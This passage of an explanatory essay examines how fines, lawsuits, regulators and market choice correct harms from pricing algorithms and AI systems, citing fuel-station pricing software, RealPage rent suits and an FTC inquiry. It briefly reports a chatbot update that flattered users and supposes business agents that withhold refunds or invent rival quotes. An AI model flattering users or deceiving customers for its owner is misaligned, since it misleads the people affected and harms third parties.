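A gas station that sells 3 million liters a year would earn an extra 96,000 euros by raising its margin 3.2 cents per liter. If it had a 5% chance of being fined each year, the fine would have to exceed 1.92 million euros to make the higher margin unprofitable on average. Where the law doesn't forbid the conduct, the expected fine is zero.

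Plaintiffs have begun to test how the law applies. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. The plaintiffs alleged that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such cases can penalize developers in a way that users' ratings never did.

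Regulators can add to that cost before any court rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony from a company it is investigating.

An inquiry can change a company's decisions before it reaches any finding. A developer that expects to hand over its test results has a reason to run the tests and act on bad results. It could also have a reason to avoid tests whose results might look bad later, unless the regulator requires them.

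### Which harms market choice corrects

Market choice works best against harms that the person choosing can notice. Users could see that the April update flattered them, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. Carro's participants lost trust in a chatbot that flattered them on questions they could check. If an AI agent wastes its owner's money or gets its owner's facts wrong, the owner has the information and the motive to replace it.

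Some harms fall on the person who chose the chatbot but are slow or hard to trace, such as the slightly less satisfying social lives in Ibrahim's study. Users won't switch chatbots over a harm they haven't connected with the one they use, so correction has to wait until researchers, reporters or the developer find the pattern.

Harms to other people are even harder to correct, because whoever chooses the agent may notice them and not mind. A firm whose agent withholds refunds or invents rival quotes can see the savings in its accounts. Choosing agents by profit then favors this conduct, just as audience preferences favored some false claims in El and Zou's experiments. Domesticating AI does not protect against these harms, since an obedient agent will do what its owner wants.

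The people harmed can push back only if they know about the harm and can go elsewhere. German drivers could compare fuel prices on their phones and, in most towns, choose among stations. But they couldn't tell which stations used the software, and where every nearby station had adopted it, they had no cheaper one to drive to.
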